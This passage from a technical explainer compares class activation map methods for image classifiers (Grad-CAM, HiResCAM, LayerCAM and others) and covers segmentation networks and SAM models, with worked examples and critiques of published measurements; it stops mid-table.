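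Both methods need hundreds of forward passes to produce one heat map, for example 512 for VGG's last convolutional layer. Cai reports that Score-CAM would take over 32 hours to process 50,000 photographs on ResNet-50, compared with 30 minutes for Grad-CAM.

**Eigen-CAM** uses neither gradients nor a class. It finds the weighted combination of the feature maps that varies most across positions. *GFR-CAM*, by Safavigerdini, Yaghooti and colleagues, gives the calculation as the leading eigenvector of the feature maps' covariance matrix. For the ear and snow maps, this formula selects the ear alone and gives the map (4, 0; 0, 0), because one cell of 4 counts for more than two cells of 2 after squaring. The map is the same for "wolf", "husky" and "teapot", so it may locate a prominent object but cannot show what contributed to a particular class score.

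Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) point out in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls* that Grad-CAM and most of its successors apply one weight to an entire feature map, even if later layers use its parts differently. HiResCAM avoids this limitation by weighting each position separately.

### ShapleyCAM and GFR-CAM

Two methods from 2025 continue these lines of work. Cai's ShapleyCAM treats the cells of the grid as players in a cooperative game whose payoff is the network's output. A cell's Shapley value is the average change in the payoff when the cell joins, over all possible orders of joining. Calculating this exactly would take far too many runs, so Cai approximates the output with its gradient and its second derivatives, which describe how the gradient itself changes:

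weight of feature map k = average over positions of (gradient − ½ × second derivatives × feature values)

Computing the product with the second derivatives takes one extra backward pass. The utility function, which Cai calls ReST, is the class score plus the logarithm of the class probability. The probability term accounts for the competing classes, and the score term keeps the map from vanishing when the class probability is close to 1.

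ShapleyCAM improves very little on Grad-CAM. On ResNet-50, it raised a combined measure of retained confidence, consistency and compactness from 78.64 to 78.77. Cai also warns that a fake method that weights almost every pixel equally can get nearly perfect results on two of the three components. The theoretical result may be more useful. When the approximation uses only the gradient and the layer is the one just before global average pooling, the values in Grad-CAM's cells are exactly the Shapley values.

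GFR-CAM extends Eigen-CAM from one map to several. It removes the first map's pattern from the feature maps, makes the next map from the strongest remaining pattern, and repeats. In examples from Safavigerdini and colleagues, successive maps highlighted a lizard's head and limbs, or different objects in the same scene. By their own equations, the linear version of the procedure, which they chose, is the same as principal component analysis (PCA), a standard method for finding the main directions of variation. In PCA, removing the first component and finding the strongest remaining direction also gives the second component. They nevertheless claim that their method improves on PCA.

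Their measurements also have problems. They report a combined score of 20.27 for GFR-CAM on ResNet-50, but their formula and the three components in the same table give about 82. In a test that removes pixels, they treat lower scores as better, although their definition gives higher scores to better maps. By that definition, the GFR-CAM score on ResNet-50 that they present as the best would be the worst. Producing several maps for one photograph is still a useful idea, but these figures cannot show that GFR-CAM does it better than Eigen-CAM.

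### What the ReLU removes

The ReLU in step 5 removes every cell where the evidence against the class outweighs the evidence for it. Selvaraju and colleagues argue that these cells probably belong to other classes. Removing the ReLU raised the error rate in their localization test from 59.7% to 75.0%. But taking the absolute value of every gradient, which treats evidence for and against the class alike, lowered the error rate from 59.7% to 58.2%. They note that most of these photographs contain only one class. The test therefore shows that the ReLU helps find objects, but not that the negative values are unimportant to the score.

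To recover them, Selvaraju and colleagues reverse the sign of every gradient before averaging. This reverses the sign of every cell in the weighted sum, so the ReLU keeps the cells it previously removed. For the husky map (4, 0; −2, −2) from the earlier table, Grad-CAM shows (4, 0; 0, 0) and the reversed version shows (0, 0; 2, 2). Displaying the sum before the ReLU, with one colour for each sign, would give the same information in one picture. Neither version shows evidence that cancels within a cell, so a cell with +5 from one feature map and −5 from another appears as zero in both.

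Selvaraju and colleagues call the reversed maps counterfactual explanations, because removing the contents of the highlighted regions should make the network more confident in the class. Gradients describe the effects of tiny changes, and removing part of an image is a large change, so this prediction needs a test on an altered photograph. The boundary between evidence for and against a class is also partly arbitrary, because lowering both snow weights in the earlier table turned the snow from evidence for "husky" into evidence against it.

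Some methods remove negative values earlier. Grad-CAM++ discards negative gradients before summing, so no feature map gets a negative weight. Cai argues that methods with an early ReLU, such as Grad-CAM++, tend to highlight the foreground whatever the class, which makes them good at localization but unreliable as explanations. Cai's example is a photograph of a cat and a dog, with a map for "yellow lady's slipper", an orchid that the network ranked as the least likely class. A good map for that class should not focus on either animal.

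### The dog in the adversarial image

An adversarial image contains changes too small for people to notice, chosen to make a network give a wrong answer. Selvaraju and colleagues altered a photograph of a boxer dog and a cat so that VGG classified it as an airliner with a probability above 0.9999. The probability of "boxer" fell from 0.40 to 1.1 × 10⁻²⁰. The Grad-CAM map for "boxer" still outlined the dog, and the one for "tiger cat" still outlined the cat. The researchers concluded that Grad-CAM is robust to adversarial noise.

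The softmax probabilities imply that the airliner score was about 46 points above the boxer score after the attack. In the original photograph, no class could have been more than about 0.4 points above "boxer". The attack may have raised the airliner score, lowered the boxer score, or both, and the probabilities alone can't distinguish these cases. Grad-CAM uses the boxer score to make the boxer map, so if only the airliner score rose, an unchanged map could be faithful to the boxer score.

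But the map could look the same even if the boxer score had fallen sharply. The table uses invented values to show three possibilities for a simple network whose map cells add up to the boxer score.

| Effect of the attack | Boxer map before the ReLU | Boxer score | Map after the ReLU and rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the airliner score rises | (3, 0; 1, 0) | 4 | (100%, 0; 33%, 0) |
| The dog evidence shrinks to a hundredth | (0.03, 0; 0.01, 0) | 0.04 | (100%, 0; 33%, 0) |
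| Strong evidence against "boxer" appears | (3, 0; 1, −40) | −36 | (100%, 0; 33%, 0) |

Rescaling hides the difference between the first two rows, and the ReLU hides the difference between the first and third.

Another experiment by Selvaraju and colleagues shows that the missing information can be useful. They made maps for a network's five most likely classes and rejected a class if the highest value in its map was below a threshold. With this rule, Grad-CAM either pointed to the right object or correctly rejected an absent class in 70.6% of cases, compared with 60.3% for an earlier method. The rule uses a map's highest value as evidence of whether the class is present, so it would not work if every map were rescaled to peak at 100%.

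The adversarial result does support a narrower claim. The dog and cat maps outlined different animals, so the network's features and gradients must still have distinguished between them after the attack. Grad-CAM was therefore robust for locating the animals in these images, but this does not explain why the network answered "airliner". To find out what the attack changed, we would need the boxer and airliner scores before and after it, and the maps before each was rescaled, shown on a common scale with their negative values included. A map of the airliner score minus the boxer score would show which regions put "airliner" ahead.

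## Why a map can highlight regions the network ignores

Because Grad-CAM gives each feature map a single channel weight, its heat map can highlight parts of the image that the later layers ignore.

### One weight for two positions

Suppose a feature map responds to white texture and has the value 3 at two positions, over snow on the left and over a white wall on the right. A fully connected layer has a separate weight for each position, and here the weights for "wolf" are 2 on the left and 0 on the right. The wolf score is 2 × 3 + 0 × 3 = 6, all of it from the snow. The gradients equal these weights, so Grad-CAM averages 2 and 0, gets a channel weight of 1 and produces the map (3, 3). This map highlights the wall as strongly as the snow, although no value at the wall's position could change the score. Multiplying each value by its own gradient gives (6, 0), which matches what each position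 contributes to the score.

Checking the total would not reveal the mistake, because both maps add up to 6. The table adds two more cases.

| Feature values | Gradients | Score | Channel weight | Grad-CAM before the ReLU | Value × gradient at each position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 3 | 2, 0 | 6 | 1 | 3, 3 | 6, 0 |
| 3, 1 | 2, −2 | 4 | 0 | 0, 0 | 6, −2 |
| 3, 3 | 3, −1 | 6 | 1 | 3, 3 | 9, −3 |

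In the second row, the opposite gradients cancel, so the Grad-CAM map is blank even though the feature map adds 4 to the score. In the third row, the wall counts against "wolf", but Grad-CAM shows it as evidence for "wolf", as strong as the snow. This map is the same as the one in the first row, where the wall has no effect.

### HiResCAM

Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, trace this problem to the averaging step. With a single weight, Grad-CAM can only scale a feature map's pattern up or down, or reverse all of its signs. Their alternative, HiResCAM, leaves out the averaging and multiplies each cell by its own gradient:

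HiResCAM at (x, y) = Σ over k of [ ∂(class score) / ∂f_k(x, y) × f_k(x, y) ]

The remaining steps are the same as in Grad-CAM, and so is the cost, because both methods need the same gradients.

Draelos and Carin prove that this map is exact if the network ends in one fully connected layer and the feature maps come from the last convolutional layer. The class score in such a network is

class score = Σ over positions of [ Σ over k of w_k(x, y) × f_k(x, y) ] + bias

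The gradient at each cell is the weight w_k(x, y), so HiResCAM's cells are exactly the terms the network adds up. This extends the original class activation map, which requires w_k to be the same at every position.

Two limits of the original map remain. Nearby snow can still affect the value of a cell over the dog. Also, adding the same amount to one position's weight for every class would change every class's map without changing any of the probabilities.

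With more than one fully connected layer, as in VGG, the proof no longer holds. In the earlier example with a score of ReLU(ear + snow − 6), HiResCAM gives the same map as Grad-CAM, whose cells add up to 8 although the score is 2. Cai shows that in such cases HiResCAM's cells are the Shapley values of a linear approximation to the layers above, so they are only as accurate as that approximation.

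Draelos and Carin compared the two methods on ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121. Both networks normally end in global average pooling, which would have made the maps identical, so the researchers replaced the pooling with a new convolutional layer and one fully connected layer. They then trained the networks on PASCAL VOC 2012, a collection of photographs with 20 classes of object. For each class, they measured the average distance between a method's map and the locations that the network had used. The distance for HiResCAM was always 0 by definition, because Draelos and Carin used its formula to define the locations used. The distance for Grad-CAM ranged from 0.63 to 3.03, which shows that averaging changed the maps of networks trained in the ordinary way.

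They also showed crowd workers 250 pairs of maps without saying which method made each map. For 18 of the 20 classes, the workers more often judged Grad-CAM's map more focused on the object. They also tended to find its highlights larger and smoother. Someone choosing between the methods by eye would therefore usually prefer Grad-CAM, the less faithful one.

Grad-CAM could hide a shortcut by failing to highlight regions the network used. For a photograph that the network labelled "potted plant", Grad-CAM highlighted only the plant, while HiResCAM also highlighted other parts of the scene. Grad-CAM can also highlight regions the network did not use. In two chest scans with lung abnormalities, it suggested that the network had relied on the heart and the body wall, while HiResCAM highlighted the lungs.

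### LayerCAM

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, in *LayerCAM*, also weight each position separately, but they keep only positive gradients:

LayerCAM at (x, y) = Σ over k of [ max(0, gradient at (x, y)) × f_k(x, y) ]

For the third row of the table, LayerCAM gives (9, 0). HiResCAM gives the same result after its ReLU because there is only one feature map. The methods differ when feature maps have opposite effects on the score at the same cell. If one adds 5 to the score there and another subtracts 5, HiResCAM shows 0 and LayerCAM shows 5. LayerCAM's cell values therefore don't add up to the score, even in a network where HiResCAM's do.

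Jiang and colleagues wanted to locate objects more precisely than the coarse grid of the last convolutional layer allows. LayerCAM gives each position in a feature map its own weight, so the dog's edges in an early map can stay bright while the trees' edges fade. It can therefore make useful maps from several layers and combine them, taking the rough location from the late layers and the detail from the early ones.

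Cai's objection to applying a ReLU before the sum also applies to LayerCAM, which sets negative gradients to zero. Feature maps that have passed through a ReLU contain no negative values either, so no feature can count against the class in a LayerCAM map. Cai concludes that the ReLU belongs after the sum, as in Grad-CAM and HiResCAM, because only the total at a position shows whether that position raised or lowered the class score.

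Both position-wise methods suit object detectors, which draw boxes around objects and score each box. *On Thin Ice* applied them to the detector Faster R-CNN because the animals in its aerial photographs were often small, faint or partly hidden. The score for a box depends mainly on the features in and around it. If a photograph shows ten similar animals, a single weight per feature map could highlight all ten when we want to explain the score for only one.

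### A network cut off from part of the image

In an ordinary network, it is hard to prove that a highlighted region had no effect on the network's output. Taimeskhanov and colleagues solved this by building networks that cannot use part of the image, so any highlighting there is an error. Grad-CAM had passed an earlier test that randomizes a network's weights, but that test doesn't check whether a map highlights regions the network ignores.

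Their theorem covers an untrained network with one convolutional layer, a ReLU, max pooling and one linear layer. The filters and the linear weights are independent random numbers from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance τ². The linear weights for the lower half of the grid are set to zero, which cuts the network off from the lower half of the image, apart from a narrow strip at the boundary. If the network has V filters, and V is greater than 20, the expected Grad-CAM value at any position is at least

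(V − 20)/√V × √(h′w′ / 16π) × τ² / (hw) × ‖m‖

Here h by w is the size of the grid before pooling, h′ by w′ is its size afterwards, and ‖m‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel values in the patch under the filter. Only ‖m‖ depends on the position, and it is positive unless the patch is completely black. Grad-CAM is therefore expected to show some heat over every patch that isn't black, including those in the unseen half.

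In the proof, each channel weight is a sum of random numbers with mean zero, so the weighted sum of the feature maps is also zero on average at every position. The ReLU then sets the negative sums to zero, which makes the average heat positive. The same calculation applies to the upper half of the image, so two patches with the same ‖m‖ have the same expected heat whether or not the network can use them. The condition of more than 20 filters comes from an inequality in the proof, but the exact expected value is positive for any number of filters.

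This result is weak evidence about practice, because an untrained network has nothing meaningful to explain. Taimeskhanov and colleagues therefore trained a modified VGG on ImageNet. They removed its last pooling step, which left a 14 by 14 grid, and fixed at zero all the weights connecting the bottom nine rows of the grid to the first fully connected layer. The receptive fields of the top five rows extend well down the image, so only the bottom 54 of the 224 pixel rows, or 24% of the image, could not affect the output at all. The network's top prediction was correct for 66.5% of images, compared with 71.5% for the same network without this restriction.

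They made two sets of 100 test images, each with one image per animal class. Each image in the first set, STACK-MIX, joins the top 170 rows of one ImageNet photograph to the bottom 54 rows of another photograph of the same class. For the second set, STACK-GEN, they used the image generator DALL·E 3 to make pictures of one animal on top of another of the same kind, then cropped them so that one animal was mostly in the unseen zone.

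For each heat map, they divided the norm of the unseen zone (the square root of the sum of its squared values) by the norm of the whole map. The table shows the averages as percentages, along with the value for a uniform map, which follows from the size of the zone. Opti-CAM searches for the channel weights that best preserve the class score when the map masks the image.

| Method | STACK-MIX | STACK-GEN |
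|---|---|---|
| HiResCAM | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Score-CAM | 19.9 | 18.5 |
| Ablation-CAM | 21.0 | 20.8 |
| Grad-CAM | 22.7 | 21.6 |
| XGrad-CAM | 23.8 | 22.8 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 28.8 | 28.5 |
| Opti-CAM | 32.7 | 32.0 |
| Eigen-CAM | 51.7 | 55.8 |
| Uniform map | 49.1 | 49.1 |

Every method with one weight per feature map put some heat in the unseen zone. Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM rerun the network to find their weights, but they still put heat there because they apply each weight to the whole feature map. Eigen-CAM doesn't use the layers above, so the block could not affect how it combined the feature maps. Eigen-CAM did slightly worse than a uniform map.

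The percentages are shares of the norm, not of the heat. Because the norm squares each value, 22.7% of the norm is only about 5% of the squared heat. Grad-CAM therefore put much less heat in the unseen zone than a uniform map would, although the correct amount was zero. However, the measure counts only the bottom 54 rows of pixels, while the fully connected layers ignored nine of the grid's 14 rows, so it leaves out any heat from ignored cells higher in the image.

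HiResCAM scores zero because the network's design makes the gradient zero at every blocked cell. LayerCAM was not in the comparison, but it would also score zero for the same reason.

HiResCAM's maps were blank over the bottom 61% of the image, although the network was cut off from only the bottom 24%. The maps correctly showed that the cells in the area between contributed nothing, but the pixels there could still affect the score through the receptive fields of the cells above them.

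The experiment shows that the error can survive training, but not that it is common. Taimeskhanov and colleagues built the network to produce the error and placed an animal of the predicted class where the network could not use it. An ordinary VGG may give some positions less weight than others, but there is no reason to expect it to ignore nine whole rows. In their slides for a talk on this research, they list larger test sets, ResNets and other heat-map methods as future work, and suggest that their network and images could become a standard check. *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls (Extended Abstract)* (Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau, 2025) presents the same theorem and measurements, without new experiments.

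### Networks in which one weight is enough

This error cannot arise if global average pooling comes directly after the feature maps, because the gradient is then the same at every cell of a feature map. Grad-CAM and HiResCAM therefore give identical maps. Draelos and Carin name ResNets, GoogLeNet and DenseNets as examples, and Cai's tests add EfficientNet and MobileNet. Taimeskhanov and colleagues defend the single linear layer in their theorem by noting that ending a network this way has been the dominant design since ResNet. But ResNets pool before that layer, so the theorem does not apply to their usual Grad-CAM maps.

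Whether Grad-CAM and HiResCAM maps agree can depend on the layer used. In ResNet-50, a ReLU comes between the last convolution and the pooling. Where the ReLU outputs zero, the gradient before it is zero, while other cells of the same feature map have a nonzero gradient. The two methods can therefore produce different maps from the last convolution, even though their maps agree after the ReLU.

In Cai's masking test, the average drop in confidence at ResNet-50's last convolution was 18.0% for HiResCAM and 16.9% for Grad-CAM. On VGG, which has no global average pooling, the drops were 25.1% and 22.7%. Grad-CAM did slightly better on both networks, but its maps contained more heat in total, so they left more of the photograph visible. These results suggest that the two methods often behave similarly in ordinary networks, but they cannot show which is more faithful.

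Comparing the two maps is an easy way to find out whether averaging matters for a particular network and layer. *A Comparison of Malware Image Transformations Using Grad-CAM and Hybrid Learning Models* (2026) did this for a classifier of malicious software converted into images. The differences were negligible, so the study used only Grad-CAM for its measurements. According to the paper, the differences are likely to be larger at intermediate layers, where the grids are finer.

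## Image segmentation: labelling every pixel

Class activation maps are too coarse to trace the outline of an object. A segmentation network can trace it because it learns from photographs in which people have marked the category of every pixel. Its output shows where the object is, though it may look like a sharper heat map. The network may have used other parts of the photograph to find the object.

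### Semantic, instance and panoptic segmentation

Suppose a street photograph shows a road under a clear sky and two parked cars, one partly hiding the other. Semantic segmentation gives every pixel a category. Both cars get the label "car" and merge into one region, so we cannot count them. Instance segmentation gives each countable object its own mask but leaves out the road and the sky. Panoptic segmentation gives every pixel a category and also gives each countable object its own number.

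| Part of the scene | Semantic | Instance | Panoptic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front car | car | car 1 | car 1 |
| Car behind it | car | car 2 | car 2 |
| Road | road | no mask | road |
| Sky | sky | no mask | sky |

### From coarse features back to pixels

A classifier produces one list of class scores for the whole photograph, while a semantic segmentation network must produce one for every pixel. For 20 classes and a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, that is about a million scores.

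The fully convolutional network (FCN), which Jonathan Long, Evan Shelhamer and Trevor Darrell introduced in 2015, adapted VGG to this task. It replaces VGG's fully connected layers with convolutions, so it can compute class scores separately at each cell of the last grid, which has 7 by 7 cells after VGG's five pooling steps. The "road" score of a cell is a weighted sum of the feature-map values at that cell plus a bias. Apart from the bias, this is the formula for a class activation map. But FCN is trained on labels that mark which pixels are road, whereas the networks behind class activation maps are trained on labels that show only that there is a road somewhere in the photograph.

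Each cell now stands for 32 by 32 pixels, so enlarging these scores gives blurred outlines and can lose a thin pole. To reduce this problem, FCN also computes class scores from the earlier 14 by 14 and 28 by 28 grids and adds them to the enlarged coarse scores. These links from early layers to late ones are called skip connections. They help because the early layers record more precisely where a car's edges are, even though the late layers are better at recognizing the car.

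U-Net, which Olaf Ronneberger, Philipp Fischer and Thomas Brox designed for microscope images in the same year, uses more layers to enlarge the grid again. Its first half, the encoder, shrinks the image through convolutions and pooling, as VGG does. Its second half, the decoder, repeatedly doubles the grid's width and height. After each doubling, it places the encoder's feature maps of the same size next to its own and applies new convolutions to both. A last layer turns the final feature maps into class scores for every pixel. These skip connections between encoder and decoder carry whole feature maps, so the decoder can learn to combine fine edges with coarse information about what the object is.

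A softmax turns the scores at each pixel into probabilities, and training lowers

loss = Σ over pixels of −log P(correct category)

A pixel adds 0.11 to the loss if the network gives its correct category a probability of 0.9, and 2.30 if the probability is 0.1. Every pixel counts equally, so missing a pole of 200 pixels adds little to the total loss in a photograph with 20,000 pixels of road. Some researchers therefore train on a measure of overlap between the predicted and correct regions instead.

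### IoU and Dice

Two measures of overlap are standard. Suppose the network marks 60 pixels as "car", the true mask has 80 pixels, and the two share 50. Together they cover 60 + 80 − 50 = 90 pixels. Intersection over union (IoU) divides the shared area by this combined area, and the Dice coefficient divides twice the shared area by the sum of the two sizes:

IoU = 50 / 90 ≈ 0.56

Dice = 2 × 50 / (60 + 80) ≈ 0.71

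Either number determines the other, since Dice = 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU). The two measures therefore always rank any two masks in the same order, but a Dice of 0.71 means a much worse mask than an IoU of 0.71. The share of correctly labelled pixels makes the mask look far better than either measure does. If the photograph has 10,000 pixels, the network got only 40 wrong (10 extra and 30 missed) and labelled 99.6% correctly. When there are several categories, researchers usually report the mean IoU, which is the average of the IoUs for each category.

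### The Segment Anything models

FCN and U-Net can only label the categories they were trained on. In promptable segmentation, the user indicates what to segment. Meta's Segment Anything Model (SAM), released in 2023, takes a photograph with a point, a box or a rough mask, and returns a mask of the indicated object without naming it. A click on a car door could mean the door or the whole car, so SAM can return several masks for one click. SAM's training data contained 11 million images and over a billion masks, according to *From SAM to SAM 2* (2024).

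SAM 2 follows an object through a video and lets the user correct its mask on any frame. *SAM 3* (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025) added two kinds of prompt, short noun phrases such as "yellow school bus" and boxes drawn around examples, and the model masks every object that matches. The table includes the paper's measurements of mean IoU over 37 image collections when the user only clicks. The SAM 2 row is for version 2.1.

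| Model | Prompt | Output | IoU after 1 click | IoU after 5 clicks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAM | Point, box or mask | One object in an image | 58.5% | 82.1% |
| SAM 2 | Point, box or mask | One object in an image or video | 66.4% | 84.3% |
| SAM 3 | The same, or a phrase or example | One object, or all that match | 66.1% | 85.1% |

SAM 3 is therefore barely better than SAM 2 at following clicks, and the main advance is in finding objects from a phrase.

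To make the training data, Carion and colleagues used one AI model to propose phrases for an image and another to propose masks. Annotators then accepted or rejected each mask and checked whether any matching object was missing. If one was, people corrected the image. At first, people did all the checking. Later, language models trained on their decisions did much of it, which roughly doubled the speed. The result was 52 million masks for 4 million different phrases, plus 1.4 billion masks that AI models made without human involvement.

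The data also included "hard negatives", phrases for things that are not in the image but SAM 3 might easily accept. Adding 30 of these per image raised its score for judging whether a concept is present from 0.44 to 0.68, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Its score for masks hardly changed (62.4 to 62.8), so recognizing a concept and outlining it are partly separate skills.

Carion and colleagues multiply these two scores on their own benchmark. SAM 3 reached 54.1, compared with 24.6 for the best earlier system and an estimated 72.8 for people. People score well below 100 partly because phrases are ambiguous. For example, annotators may disagree about whether a "mirror" includes its frame. On LVIS, an older collection with a fixed list of categories, SAM 3 scored about 48.5 in average precision, compared with 38.5 for the best earlier system that had not trained on it. Meta's update, *SAM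 3.1*, tracks several objects in a video together, whereas SAM 3 needed a separate pass for each.

### Why a mask doesn't show what a network relied on

If SAM 3 draws a perfect outline around the husky that a classifier mistook for a wolf, the outline tells us nothing about the mistake. SAM 3 has no access to the classifier's weights, features or scores, so it would draw the same outline whatever the classifier had relied on. The outline helps explain the classifier only when we combine it with information from the classifier, for example by painting over the dog and running the classifier again.

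A mask also doesn't reliably show which parts of the image the network relied on to produce it. The loss only measures whether the label at each pixel is correct, so the network isn't penalized for using evidence from elsewhere in the image. The score of a road pixel, for example, can depend on anything in its receptive field, including cars.

Shetty, Schiele and Fritz (2018), in *Not Using the Car to See the Sidewalk*, tested this by removing one object at a time from photographs. They cut out each object along a hand-drawn outline, and a separate network filled the hole with plausible background. They counted how often the IoU of each remaining category changed by more than a set threshold. They tested UPerNet, a network trained on ADE20K, a collection of everyday scenes. Removing cars changed the IoU by more than the threshold in 21% of cases for "road" and 22% for "sidewalk". In one example,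 the network marked a sidewalk where there was none.

These percentages include improvements as well as errors, and the filled-in patches might disturb the network. Shetty and colleagues reply that each category was sensitive to the removal of only a few kinds of object, whereas a reaction to the patches should appear whichever object was removed. This is a good argument against a general reaction, but cars usually stand on the road, so filling the hole left by a removed car also changes the road.

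The unedited photographs are useful here because they contain no patches. The table compares the IoU of the original network with that of a network trained partly on photographs with objects removed, on 258 photographs with cars and 149 without.

| Training | Road, with cars | Road, without cars | Sidewalk, with cars | Sidewalk, without cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.86 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.40 |
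| With objects removed | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.46 |

Streets without cars may be harder to segment for other reasons, so the missing cars probably explain only part of the difference between 0.86 and 0.68. But the new training helped only on photographs without cars, which suggests that some of the difference did come from the network's reliance on cars. After this training, removing cars changed the IoU of "road" in 9% of cases and of "sidewalk" in 14%.

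Removing objects tests only the context that the researcher thinks of. Hoyer, Munoz and colleagues (2019), in *Grid Saliency for Context Explanations of Semantic Segmentation*, search for it instead. They paint everything outside a chosen segment in one colour, then restore as little of the surroundings as the network needs to label the segment as confidently as before. The search minimizes

λ × restored area + average fall in the class prediction inside the segment

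where λ sets how costly it is to restore a pixel. If the network needs no context, nothing is restored.

To check the method, Hoyer and colleagues made images of handwritten digits in which one digit always appeared with a particular texture, in either the upper or the lower half of the background. Over 90% of the context that their method highlighted was in the correct half. For three gradient-based methods, the share was about 50%, no better than guessing.

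They then applied it to Cityscapes, a collection of street photographs. When the network correctly labelled someone as a "rider", 22% of the highlighted context was on bicycles. When it mistook a rider for a "person", the share was 10%. The network may therefore use the bicycle to recognize the rider, but the correctly and incorrectly labelled areas also cover different parts of the body. In one photograph, the network labelled the legs correctly and the upper body incorrectly, and the legs are closer to the bicycle. Hoyer and colleagues found more direct evidence in an image of a cow on a road, which a network labelled as a horse. When they removed the surroundings, it labelled the same pixels "cow".

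Context can also act as a shortcut in medical images. Sonographers often add text and small measuring marks, called calipers, to ultrasound images. *Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Segmentation* (Lin, Weng and colleagues, 2024) trained a network on such images and then erased the marks from the test images. The average Dice fell from 77% to 71% for views of the fetal head, and by less for the other three views. Erasing might have damaged the images, but the paper also used 110 screen recordings in which the sonographer froze the picture before adding the marks. The network's masks from before and after the marks were added overlapped with an average Dice of only 82% to 95%, depending on the view, even though the anatomy was identical. For a network trained on images without marks, the overlap was 95% to 99%.

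Their other example involves the border of zeros that convolutions add around the photograph. This border falls within the receptive fields of pixels near the edge. In a collection of skin photographs, the lesions were almost always near the centre. A U-Net trained on them labelled pixels near the edge as background and missed lesions there. Training on off-centre crops largely solved the problem.

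Relying on context is sometimes reasonable. Shetty and colleagues found that removing a plant changed the IoU of its pot in 50% of cases, often because the empty pot looked like a trash can. *Inspiring the Next Generation of Segment Anything Models* (2024) lists camouflaged animals and medical lesions among the targets that a network can separate only by considering their surroundings. Dependence on context is harmful if that context will be missing when people use the network.

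SAM 3 uses context by design. It calculates the score of each candidate object as

P(the concept is in the image) × P(the candidate matches, if the concept is in the image)

Carion and colleagues gave the first factor, the presence score, its own part of the network because recognizing a concept benefits from the whole image, while locating it is a local task. If the presence score is 0.3 and a candidate's match is 0.95, the product is 0.285. This is below the 0.5 threshold they use in their tests, so SAM 3 returns no mask.

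*SAM 3 Sees More Than It Detects* (2026) reports that one part of SAM 3, which labels individual pixels, locates camouflaged objects and edges, but a low presence score suppresses the detection. A missing mask therefore doesn't prove that the network failed to locate the object.

The opposite mistake occurs too. In *From Pixels to Concepts*, Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026) edited a photograph of a teddy bear to put snow behind it. SAM 3 correctly masked the bear for the phrase "teddy bear", but it also masked it with high confidence for "polar bear". The outline was accurate both times, so IoU alone would not reveal the mistake. The snow may have caused it, but we would need to try "polar bear" on the original photograph to check, because SAM 3 might mask the bear for that phrase there too. Across the paper's 2,146 edited images, models often produced accurate masks for misleading phrases.

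### Seg-Grad-CAM

To find out what supported a mask, we can apply Grad-CAM to the segmentation network itself. Grad-CAM needs a single number to explain, but the network produces a class score for every pixel. Vinogradova, Dibrov and Myers (2020), in *Towards Interpretable Semantic Segmentation via Gradient-weighted Class Activation Mapping*, add up the scores of the pixels we want to explain:

target = Σ over the chosen pixels of the class score at that pixel

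The other steps are the same as in Grad-CAM. The chosen area can be a single pixel, one car or the whole image. Vinogradova and colleagues call the method Seg-Grad-CAM and tried it on a U-Net trained on Cityscapes. In the map for "sky" over the whole image, the hottest area was a tree. They suggest that trees may help the network predict sky, but did not test this by altering the tree.

The result depends heavily on the layer. Vinogradova and colleagues found the layers at the bottom of the U, where the grid is smallest, the most informative. Maps from later layers looked more and more like the class scores and the mask. This resemblance follows from how the maps are calculated. If the last step computes each pixel's score as a weighted sum of the feature maps at that pixel, the gradient of the target with respect to feature map k is its weight w_k at every chosen pixel and 0 elsewhere. Averaging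 gives w_k times the share of pixels we chose. The map is then the network's grid of class scores, without the bias and multiplied by that share. After rescaling, it is the same whether we choose one pixel or a thousand, so it doesn't show what the network relied on to label those pixels.

At earlier layers, Seg-Grad-CAM, like Grad-CAM, has the fault of using one weight for a whole feature map. The chosen pixels affect only these weights, so the map can highlight areas outside their receptive fields, as Vinogradova and colleagues point out. The highlighted tree might be an error of this kind for at least some of the sky pixels.

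*Leveraging CAM Algorithms for Explaining Medical Semantic Segmentation* (2024) corrects this by weighting each cell separately, as HiResCAM does, so cells that cannot affect the chosen pixels stay blank. But at the last layer, this version highlights only the chosen pixels, so it cannot show context there either.

Sakib, Aranya and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion*, note that the papers introducing Seg-Grad-CAM and a position-wise successor, Seg-XRes-CAM, judged their maps only by eye. In their benchmark, they take the pixels inside the target mask, cover the 20% that the map rates highest with the average colour, and measure how much the average class probability in the mask falls. A larger fall gives the map a better score. The best-scoring maps were made by covering squares of the image and measuring the same probability,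 which is unsurprising because the test uses almost the same operation.

The benchmark also covers up the hottest pixels outside the mask and counts a large resulting change as a fault, called "leakage". This is reasonable if the aim is to keep the heat on the object, but it conflicts with measuring faithfulness. If a network recognizes the road partly by the cars on it, a faithful map for "road" should highlight the cars. Covering them would then lower the road probability, and the map would score worse because it highlighted them.

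## Turning heat maps into masks, and judging heat maps by masks

Outlining objects by hand is slow, so researchers have long tried to get boxes and masks from the heat maps of ordinary classifiers. This is a form of weak supervision, in which a system learns to locate or segment objects from image-level labels alone. Researchers also compare heat maps with object outlines to judge how well the maps explain the classifier. But a map that locates dogs well may still be a poor guide to what the classifier relied on.

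### From a heat map to a box

Zhou and colleagues kept the positions where the class activation map was above 20% of its maximum, took the largest connected region, and drew the tightest box around it. They did this for each of the network's five best guesses and counted an image as an error unless one guess had the right class and a good enough box. On ImageNet's validation photographs, their version of GoogLeNet had an error rate of 43.0% with average pooling and 45.3% with max pooling. The original GoogLeNet had a higher error rate, 49.3%, which they attribute to its coarser 7 by 7 grid.

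"Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization" reported an error rate of 37.1% on the test photographs, close to the 34.2% of an AlexNet trained on boxes. This result was partly due to submitting both a tight and a loose box for each of the top two guesses, and a loose box for the third. With the ordinary rule for choosing boxes, the error rate was 42.9%. A GoogLeNet trained on boxes reached 26.7%, so training without boxes still led to more errors.

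The 20% threshold can determine which of two methods looks better. The photograph in the table has five equal strips, four showing parts of a dog and one showing snow. Both maps give the snow the lowest value.

| Map | Head | Shoulder | Flank | Tail | Snow | IoU at 20% | IoU at 8% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
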